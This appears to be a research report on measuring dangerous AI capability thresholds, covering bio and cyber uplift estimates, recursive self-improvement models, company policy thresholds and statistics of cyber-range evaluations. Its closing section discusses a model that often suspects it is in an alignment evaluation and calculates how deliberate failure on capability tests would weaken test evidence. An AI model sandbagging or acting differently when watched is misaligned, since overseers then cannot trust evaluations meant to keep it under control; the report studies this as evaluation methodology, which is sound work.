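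A more modest aim is to estimate how much AI changes an attacker's chance of success. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, from planning to delivery, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage. Help therefore matters most at the stage where the attacker is least likely to succeed. If a group already has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly, even perfect planning advice can only double its overall chance. If it has a 1% chance of completing a later stage, help with that stage could raise its overall chance as much as a hundredfold.

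Most existing tests measure knowledge useful for planning and design. There are no agreed tests for the later stages, where practical skill and physical materials are the main barriers. A trial by RAND, an American research organisation, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people made with and without the AI models of the time. But the trial scored whole plans, so its results cannot be used to estimate a probability for each stage. The barriers may also be weakening as developers connect AI to laboratory equipment, so a good estimate could soon be out of date.

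Anterola and colleagues suggest that a future threshold could require a doubling of the overall chance of success, driven by gains at the hardest stages. Experts have not yet produced the estimates such a threshold would need, and a doubling would not measure harm. Koessler and colleagues make the general point that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds far less risk than doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance, and nobody knows which is closer to the real figure for biological attacks.

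### What aviation and nuclear engineers can measure

Regulators can ask for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours because engineers can estimate such a low rate from accident records and tests of the parts. If an aircraft needs only one of two independent systems, and each fails about once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A fault tree extends this reasoning to a whole machine by mapping which combinations of small failures would cause a disaster.

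Jackson and colleagues write that the US nuclear regulator's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of such methods to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. They explain that the approach works when engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. That is much harder for a general-purpose technology. Attackers also adapt, so blocking one route may only send them to another. The chances of success at different stages are rarely independent, because an AI model that gets better at writing malware will probably also get better at hiding it. A risk model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that might be related, and most current risk models treat all the quantities as independent.

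The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* sums up the doubts at its 2025 workshop about borrowing limits from these industries as "Beware the analogy". Some participants replied that nuclear power had once been new too, and the Reactor Safety Study gives them some support. Published four years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the study had to estimate the probability of a severe accident without a long record of such accidents. But it could draw on failure rates for pumps and valves. The closest equivalent for AI is data on the individual stages of an attack, which researchers have begun to collect for cyberattacks but mostly lack for biological ones. Workshop participants similarly warned against applying one standard to every kind of risk when the evidence differs so much.

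Even with good data, someone must decide how much risk to accept. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. In between, operators must reduce the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and few have weighed costs and benefits systematically. Koessler and colleagues argue that governments should ideally decide how much AI risk to accept, since companies have weaker incentives to protect the public from risks their products create.

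### Whether to put numbers on these risks

The best argument for numbers is that companies accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, whether or not they write it down. Stelling and colleagues make this point about Google DeepMind, which they urge to state the risk tolerance it uses now, even if the science is immature. Critics can also check a published estimate in a way they can't check a word like "severe". Because Anterola and colleagues listed their inputs, readers can see that vetted access passes their benchmark only on an untested assumption. Even rough estimates can help in choosing between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still point to the same safeguard as the one that would prevent the most.

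However, nobody can test these estimates against real catastrophes, because waiting for enough of them would defeat the purpose of a risk model. Checks within the model are a poor substitute. For example, Anterola and colleagues estimate in two ways the chance that an AI-assisted attack on a large company succeeds. Simulating the attack gives 60%, while multiplying separate estimates for each stage gives 8.4%, and they do not resolve the difference. Risk models also cover only the scenarios that someone thought to include, so they tend to give a lower bound on total risk, whereas a safety limit needs an upper bound.

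The company that estimates a model's risk may also want to release it. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people assess each stage of an attack, preferably including outsiders, so that no one person can control the overall risk estimate.

These are strong reasons not to base a release decision on an estimate alone. They count less against making an estimate, because doing so shows which missing facts matter most. In the cyber calculation, the inputs with the least support are those for how well access restrictions work. A developer could start to replace them by measuring how often people with false identities pass its checks.

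## Whether AI progress has a tipping point of its own

People choose where to set capability thresholds, whereas an ice sheet has a real tipping point. AI progress might have something like a tipping point if abilities appear suddenly as models grow, or if AI speeds up AI research.

### Sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had. On some tasks, including arithmetic, scores were no better than chance across a wide range of model sizes, then rose steeply as models got larger. If dangerous abilities arrived this way, tests of weaker models would give no warning.

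Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the sudden jumps in ability seen as models grow came from the choice of metric. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and larger models get each digit right steadily more often. If the metric gives credit only when all ten digits are right, the score can stay near zero and then rise sharply.

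| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 100% |

Scoring a model's numerical answers digit by digit shows steady progress, while giving credit only for perfect answers shows almost no progress and then a sudden jump.

Later work suggests that the metric does not explain every jump. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with smooth scoring. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training.

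The choice of metric also affects whether AI progress as a whole seems to have sped up. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. But one of its four metrics, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

A jump in performance that depends on the metric can still matter. A cyberattack with ten necessary steps is like the ten-digit sum, because the attacker gains little until nearly every step succeeds. But such a jump is not a tipping point in the climate scientists' sense, because it does not cause the model to improve further.

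### A model of AI that improves AI

AI that helps with AI research could create that kind of feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models it using algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability. Developers can now match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with about 1/700 of the computation needed in 2019.

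A rise in A affects later research in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it produces more capable models, which can help to find it. If the number of researchers and chips stays fixed, a simple version of the model is

dA/dt = k × A<sup>E</sup>

Here k sets the overall speed, and E is the strength of the feedback. When A rises by 1%, the improvement per year rises by E%. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took a year.

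| Feedback strength (E) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Progress keeps accelerating on its own only if E is greater than 1. In the last row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 41 months. Economists call this an intelligence explosion, though in reality some limit would stop it.

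E is the sum of two parts:

E = s + r × c

The first part, s, is the direct effect of past progress on further discovery. In industries from farming to semiconductors, it is well below 1 because good ideas become harder to find. The second part is the loop through AI, where c is how much efficiency gains improve a model's abilities and r is how much those abilities speed up research. If s is 0.5, the loop has to contribute more than 0.5 for progress to pass the tipping point.

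This is a real change of regime, but it would be hard to see at first. Each doubling takes about 3.5% longer than the one before if E is 0.95, and about 3.4% less time if E is 1.05. An observer with noisy data could take years to tell the two apart.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives a similar condition using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Improvements amplify each other when this number is above 1. The number depends on the whole research system, including how much of the gain from each discovery survives testing and reaches the next model, so it need not pass 1 at any particular level of AI ability. Fast progress doesn't prove that the number is above 1, because more chips and staff also speed up progress.

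Burtsev also shows that several companies could cross the tipping point together when none has crossed it alone. Suppose there are only two companies, and each improvement at one leads to further improvements worth 0.6 as much there and 0.5 as much at the other. Neither company can sustain an acceleration by itself, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. If each company tested only its own research, both could miss the combined acceleration.

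Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI is to this tipping point. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test scores into one. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year, so they assumed that a 1% increase in effort raises efficiency by about 1%. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 0.065).

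Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A gain of 9% per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points.

The fourfold figure comes from a survey and is probably too high, which would put AI further below the tipping point. However, 9% is an average. If early coding agents helped little and nearly all of the gain came with the last nine points, each of those points added roughly as much as the condition requires. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

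### What could stop the loop

Research takes experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If AI supplies far more labour but the number of chips stays the same, the extra researchers may wait for results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how well labour can replace computation, but their estimates were inconclusive.

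Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a shortage of chips. He thinks this rules out the strongest version of the objection, though the shortage could still come later. He assumes that AI labour caused the speed-up, which other observers dispute.

Some algorithms also help mainly in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If companies stopped adding chips, they could not reach the scale at which such techniques help most. Past estimates of algorithmic progress may therefore include gains that depended on growing computation. Davidson expects the error to be small, because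 he thinks companies measure progress every few months, and computation grows little in that time.

AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose a training run spends half its computation on each of two processes, and AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one of them. The total falls by about half, but improving that process further then saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, make a similar point by comparing AI agents to robots that help people pick apples but take the low-hanging fruit.

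Data could be another limit. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of methods and datasets published from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, while better models improved it 3.7-fold. AI that only improves algorithms would miss the larger source of gains, at least at this small scale. But AI could also help produce data, for example by designing the practice tasks that developers use in later training.

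None of these objections is decisive. In a note on the economic model, METR (2026) calls the evidence for each bottleneck less than overwhelming and does not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### How three companies define the threshold

People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI that helps its developers to AI that designs its successor on its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the second meaning and concludes that AI has not reached that point. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are more specific, and each includes a threshold based on how much faster AI progress has become.

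| Company | Required speed | Compared with | Duration | Required cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Double | Both the expected rate and the fastest extended rate without significant AI help | Not stated | Automation is plausibly a substantial cause |
| OpenAI | Five times | 2024 | Several months | The model causes it |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Not stated | Use of the model leads to it |

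A model also crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement covers an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

None of these definitions directly tests whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. Research could run at double speed indefinitely with E at exactly 1, and progress could still slow under full automation if new ideas became hard enough to find. Anthropic's definition comes closest, because it also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

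Anthropic has made this threshold harder to cross. In April 2026, version 3.2 of its policy compared progress only with the expected rate and required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration. By July, Anthropic had added a comparison with the fastest extended rate, measured over at least three model generations, and changed "could" to "seems likely to". The stricter wording makes false alarms from a single good year less likely, but a model that would have triggered a response in April might not trigger one now.

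### Why double the rate turns 9 into 81

A footnote in Anthropic's policy illustrates "double the rate of progress". Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation and become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scale-up", equivalent to using nine times the computation with the old algorithms. Two normal years give 9 × 9, or 81. Doubling the rate means fitting those two years of progress into one, so the yearly figure rises from 9 to 81, not to 18.

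Doubling researchers' productivity does much less. Even if it doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would rise ninefold in a year instead of threefold, while computation would still triple. The combined gain would be 27-fold, equal to a year and a half of normal progress. For an 81-fold gain, equal to two years of normal progress, with the same growth in computation, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold in a year, which normally takes three years.

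The real effect would probably be smaller still, since research also depends on experiments. If people and experimental computation contribute equally, doubling people's productivity raises research effort by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Efficiency then rises about 4.7-fold and the total about 14-fold, which is only 1.2 times the normal rate.

Counting code exaggerates the effect even more. Anthropic has reported that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this increase implies, on standard economic assumptions, that individual researchers are somewhat more than twice as productive. An eightfold rise in code could therefore accompany a modest rise in the speed of progress.

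### A common test of the trend

Anterola and colleagues looked for a minimum threshold consistent with all three companies' wording. They chose progress of at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. Three months at that rate produces 15 months of normal progress, one year more than usual. At Anthropic's double rate, gaining that extra year would take a full year.

Their test has three steps:

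1. Measure progress with a broad index of test scores, such as the ECI.
2. Calculate the normal yearly gain over a fixed period, such as 2024. If the period moved forward each year, a steady acceleration would keep raising its own baseline.
3. Compare a company's newest leading model with one it released at least three months earlier. The company has crossed the threshold if the yearly gain is at least five times normal.

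The test has been tried on Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145, so scores rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year. Between two earlier Claude models, the rate was 16.4 points a year. Progress had therefore become 2.66 times as fast, which is more than double the earlier rate but well short of five times.

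The test does not identify the cause of an acceleration, but Anterola and colleagues argue that faster progress could justify more safety measures whatever the cause, because society has less time to adapt. A model's score reflects research done before the model existed, so any help Mythos Preview gives to AI research would show up only in the scores of later models. The test also uses release dates, so a company could lower its measured rate of progress by delaying a release.

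Whether the pace of progress has doubled can also depend on whether one treats Mythos as a one-off gain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew a METR chart of Anthropic's progress and found that the data fit a jump in ability with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A single straight line through the same points would turn the jump into a steeper slope.

### Applying the definitions to the 2026 data

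In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a measure that companies could share (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times faster.

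If progress is measured by loss, OpenAI would pass the test that Anterola and colleagues propose. But loss captures only the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems by practising. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss therefore missed much of the progress before 2026, so the sevenfold figure probably overstates how much progress in ability has sped up.

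OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how much work AI does inside the company. By mid-August, AI agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since records began in January 2025, though the company also had much more computing power. OpenAI concluded that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

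These figures measure inputs to research, not progress. Even if an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, labour would have risen only about fourfold. Research effort would then have doubled if labour and experimental computation contributed equally. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of agent use, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

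The loss data cover only OpenAI's models, but they can be held up against all three definitions:

| Requirement | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could replace all researchers (Anthropic) | Not met at OpenAI by August: people set priorities and intervened in over half of successful 4-to-8-hour tasks |
| Progress at double speed (Anthropic) | Met for loss, but the policy refers to overall capabilities |
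| Automation plausibly a substantial cause (Anthropic) | Probably met, given how much agents are used |
| Five times the speed of 2024 for several months (OpenAI) | Met for loss against 2022–2025, but not shown for a full generation of models |
| The model causes the acceleration (OpenAI) | Not shown |
| Substantial acceleration through use of the model (Google DeepMind) | Acceleration met for loss; cause not shown |

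### What would show that automation is the cause

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler possible explanation for the fall in OpenAI's loss. It notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI had also struggled to scale up pretraining in that time, so it may have had unused computing power to apply once it solved the problem. At the old rate, two years of research would lower loss by only about 0.044, so the explanation works only if the extra computation contributed a lot or the old rate was unusually low. gw presents it only as a hypothesis against which to compare others.

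Anthropic's acceleration may also have an ordinary cause. The discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Few people credited AI agents with OpenAI's speedup, since agents were still weak, so Anthropic's may come from the same improvement in training, made later.

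If OpenAI was catching up on delayed research, its loss should fall more slowly once the stored ideas and spare chips run out. If automation is driving the progress, it should stay fast even when staff and computation stop growing, and it should be fastest in the kinds of research that agents do most. The two explanations will be hard to tell apart if a company keeps adding chips.

A company could get better evidence from an experiment that randomly assigns its newest model to some research teams and the previous one to others, gives both groups equal staff and computing power, and compares how much each improves training efficiency. It could then work out how much one more ECI point adds to research effort and compare the result with the 15% that a self-sustaining acceleration requires. METR (2026) warns that such experiments are very difficult to run accurately. Benchmarks are hard to use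 instead because most lack a human score for comparison and many use simpler problems than those at leading companies.

Companies could publish useful data without running any experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how much computation they used to train each model, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produced. OpenAI has released some data of this kind, but outsiders still know almost nothing about how companies divide their research spending.

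Outside reviewers with access to a company can see more than they can publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the cause.

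Anthropic's definition lets the company act while the cause of an acceleration is still uncertain, because automation only has to be a plausible explanation. OpenAI's definition, read strictly, requires that the model cause the acceleration. If the feedback did become self-sustaining, proof might come only after several more generations of models.

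## Measuring whether a model has reached a threshold

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability more directly than its effect on the pace of research, because they can build a computer network and let the model attack it. Even so, to determine whether the model has reached a threshold, someone has to describe the threat, choose an indicator (a measurable quantity that stands in for the dangerous ability), build a test, get the model to perform at its full ability, set a statistical rule and interpret the result. A mistake at any of these steps can make the conclusion wrong.

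### From a threat to a test

Developers usually begin with experts' accounts of how an attack might unfold. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the tests that follow. The least demanding test compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower, it probably needs no further testing. If it is stronger, testers can check for a specific ability that attackers lack, such as laboratory skill. The most demanding tests simulate a large part of the attack.

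The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulation of this kind called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes it as a company network that a model must take over in 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

This simulation models an attack on a small, weakly defended company. OpenAI's Critical level concerns hardened targets, so even ten successes out of ten would not show that a model had reached it. Failure would be more informative, since a model that cannot take over an easy target is unlikely to take over a hard one. Easy tests are therefore more useful for ruling an ability out than for confirming it, which is better done with hard tests.

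Anterola and colleagues wanted an indicator for cyberattacks that met three criteria: scores still had room to rise, independent testers had validated it, and it was directly relevant to risk. They rejected Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, because models already solved about 93% of it. On CyberGym, which uses real software flaws, the best score on the full set of 1,507 tasks was about 20%, but OpenAI reported 82% for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own test software. The 32-step network came closest to meeting all three criteria, although no independent group had replicated AISI's results.

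A single test can supply more than one indicator. The average number of steps completed includes partial progress, so it can rise long before any model finishes. The share of attempts that end in full control of the network is a more direct measure of the harm. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in its first test and finished three times in ten. The completion rate alone would have shown no progress before April 2026.

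### How much a model may spend

AISI let models generate up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of words) per attempt at an attack, and this limit strongly affects the result. Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 10 steps on average with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. Across the models AISI compared, a tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

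If another tenfold increase added another six steps, Opus 4.6 would reach 22 steps with a billion tokens, the same average as Mythos Preview with 100 million. This is only an extrapolation, and the later steps may be harder. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported AISI's estimate that a 100-million-token attempt with Opus cost about $85, so a billion tokens would cost about $850, an amount that would deter few serious attackers.

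Anterola and colleagues therefore include the token budget and the software that connects the model to the network in their proposed threshold, so that outsiders can compare results from different companies. The same budget can still differ widely in price between models. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, the same 100 million tokens cost $1.19, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus.

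Testers also have to distinguish inability from refusal, because a model that refuses to attack the network will score zero however capable it is. AISI switched off the safeguards of OpenAI's strongest models before testing them later in 2026, so its results show what someone might do with a stolen or manipulated model, not what ordinary customers can do.

### What ten attempts can show

The results below are all for the 32-step network, with a budget of 100 million tokens. The last column gives exact 95% confidence intervals, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with each result.

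| Model | Full completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |

For Opus 4.6, the upper end of the interval is the success rate p at which ten failures in a row would have only a 2.5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)<sup>10</sup> = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.31

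Ten failures cannot distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds almost a third of the time. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of Opus 4.6 as below 5%, but to establish that with the same confidence, testers would need 72 straight failures, at a total cost of about $6,000. The evidence on Claude Opus 4.5 is even weaker. The model failed 15 times, but AISI gave only five of those attempts the full budget, and five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 52%.

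Completions are also weak evidence about which model is stronger. If Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were equally able and had two successes between them in 20 attempts, both successes would go to the same model 47% of the time. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six completions could easily be chance as well. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts, which is better evidence that it had improved (ARY News, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

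Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards once the lower end of the interval is above zero. They chose zero partly because a company would find it harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%, which somebody would have to justify. No model released before 2026 had completed the network, so the first success also marked a real change.

But any single success meets this rule, however many attempts fail. A model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed, so one success is enough to exclude zero. For one success in n attempts, the lower end of the interval is

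1 − 0.975<sup>1/n</sup>

This is about 0.25% for ten attempts and 0.025% for a hundred, and both are above zero. The number of attempts therefore determines how easily a model triggers the rule:

| True success rate | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | Almost 100% |

A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could run five attempts instead of 50. Anterola and colleagues require testers to fix the number in advance, which prevents a company from stopping when the results suit it. Whoever picks the number still decides how strict the threshold is, so the rule involves the same kind of choice as a 5% limit.

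A stricter rule could require the lower end of the estimated range to be above 5%, which would take three successes in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 would fall short with two successes, but the news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports three, which would be enough. With so few attempts, one disputed result could determine whether a company had to act. More attempts would help under any rule, and if a policy specified both a success rate and a number of attempts, readers could see how strict it was.

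### When a test becomes too easy

In April 2026, AISI warned that simulations without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models. It was right, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 later came close to completing the whole 32-step attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another cybersecurity test. A top score on such a test, which researchers call saturated, still shows that a model has at least the ability the test requires, but not how much more it has.

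AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to last much longer.

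Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and eleven out of eleven with one as low as 72%. Completions cannot show which of the two models is better at this, but time and cost still can. The median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Once success is nearly certain, time and cost may be the more useful indicators because they affect how many attacks someone could carry out.

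An evaluation that reports results from "completed" runs also needs a rule for the runs that did not finish. Leaving out a run is reasonable if the test equipment broke, but it inflates the model's success rate if the run stopped because the model got stuck. The choice would matter little here, since even 11 successes in 12 runs would put the true rate above about 60%, but it could change the conclusion for a weaker model.

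*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists reasons why real networks might be harder to attack. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff or AI system responding to the intrusion. AISI had to turn off one protective feature of Windows, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on.

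Other limitations could have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding the model could improve the results. It also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. These errors push in opposite directions, but nobody knows their sizes, so we can't assume they cancel out.

### Why testers can disagree about the same model

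AISI said its results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, gives average success rates of 100% both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on avoiding detection, almost the same as the older model. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets.

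These findings need not conflict, because a network can follow most recommended security practices, as Zero Energy does, and still fall short of what Irregular calls fully hardened. OpenAI's definition of Critical does not specify what "hardened" means, so better tests cannot determine how strong the defences must be. OpenAI could settle the disagreement by listing the required defences in its policy, including whether people must monitor the network.

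The Irregular results also show how combining scores can mislead. An average across all three areas would rise only from 77% to 84%, hiding both the perfect scores and the lack of improvement in avoiding detection. Which of these matters more depends on the threat. Poor concealment would be a bigger problem for a spy who wanted to stay inside a network for months than for a criminal who needed only a few hours.

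### Knowledge tests and laboratory trials

Biological attacks require physical work, so the ability to help with them cannot be tested entirely on computers, as hacking can. Developers often begin with knowledge tests because they are quick. The Frontier Model Forum's examples include LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research tasks, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions on knowledge related to weapons. A model that does poorly on these tests probably cannot teach a novice much, but a high score does not show that a novice could use the model's answers successfully in a lab.

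An uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps people with a task by giving some people the model and others only ordinary resources, then comparing how well they do. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a small trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The average score was about 2.5 times as high with the model, but the trial did not test whether participants could carry out their plans.

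A larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), tested practical skill. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

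The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no meaningful help. A 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. The upper end would mean that AI had roughly doubled the success rate. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would require about 320 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

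Results for the separate tasks were more favourable to AI, with people who used it doing better on four of the five. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though chance could explain the gap. Pooling the tasks gave an estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. A 1.4-fold improvement at each of three independent stages would raise the overall chance of success 2.7-fold, but too few people in the trial completed the sequence to show whether that happened.

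The findings of 2.5 times better plans and no significant gain in the laboratory are compatible because the two trials measured different things. Together they suggest that companies should not infer practical help from a written plan. The laboratory trial is closer to the harm but much slower. By the time its results appeared in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and was releasing Opus 4.6.

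That same month, Anthropic called this situation a "zone of ambiguity." Its models passed many of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results didn't make a strong case that it was high either. Longer studies could in principle settle the question, but stronger models arrive before the studies end.

Anthropic responded by adding safeguards without waiting for proof. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. However, Anthropic found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading the rest of the industry to act. Competitors can look at the same ambiguous evidence and decide not to take precautions.

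### Models that suspect a test

All these tests rely on a model trying equally hard in testing and in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. In 96% of cases in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example whether it follows rules when breaking them would help it finish a task.

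A model that suspects it is being tested isn't necessarily deceiving the testers, and it may behave just as well when it suspects nothing. But this is now hard to check. Testers would normally compare the cases in which the model was suspicious with those in which it was not, and with suspicion at 96%, only about four cases in a hundred fall in the second group. The problem would be smaller if the model were just as suspicious in ordinary use, because its behaviour in tests would then be a better guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

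The 96% figure does not come from tests of dangerous ability, where the main worry is that a model might fail on purpose. Suppose a model can complete a simulated attack 26% of the time. If it tries its best, it has about a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures are fairly strong evidence against that level of ability. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that such a model would deliberately fail every attempt. The chance of ten failures rises to about 14%:

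0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 0.14

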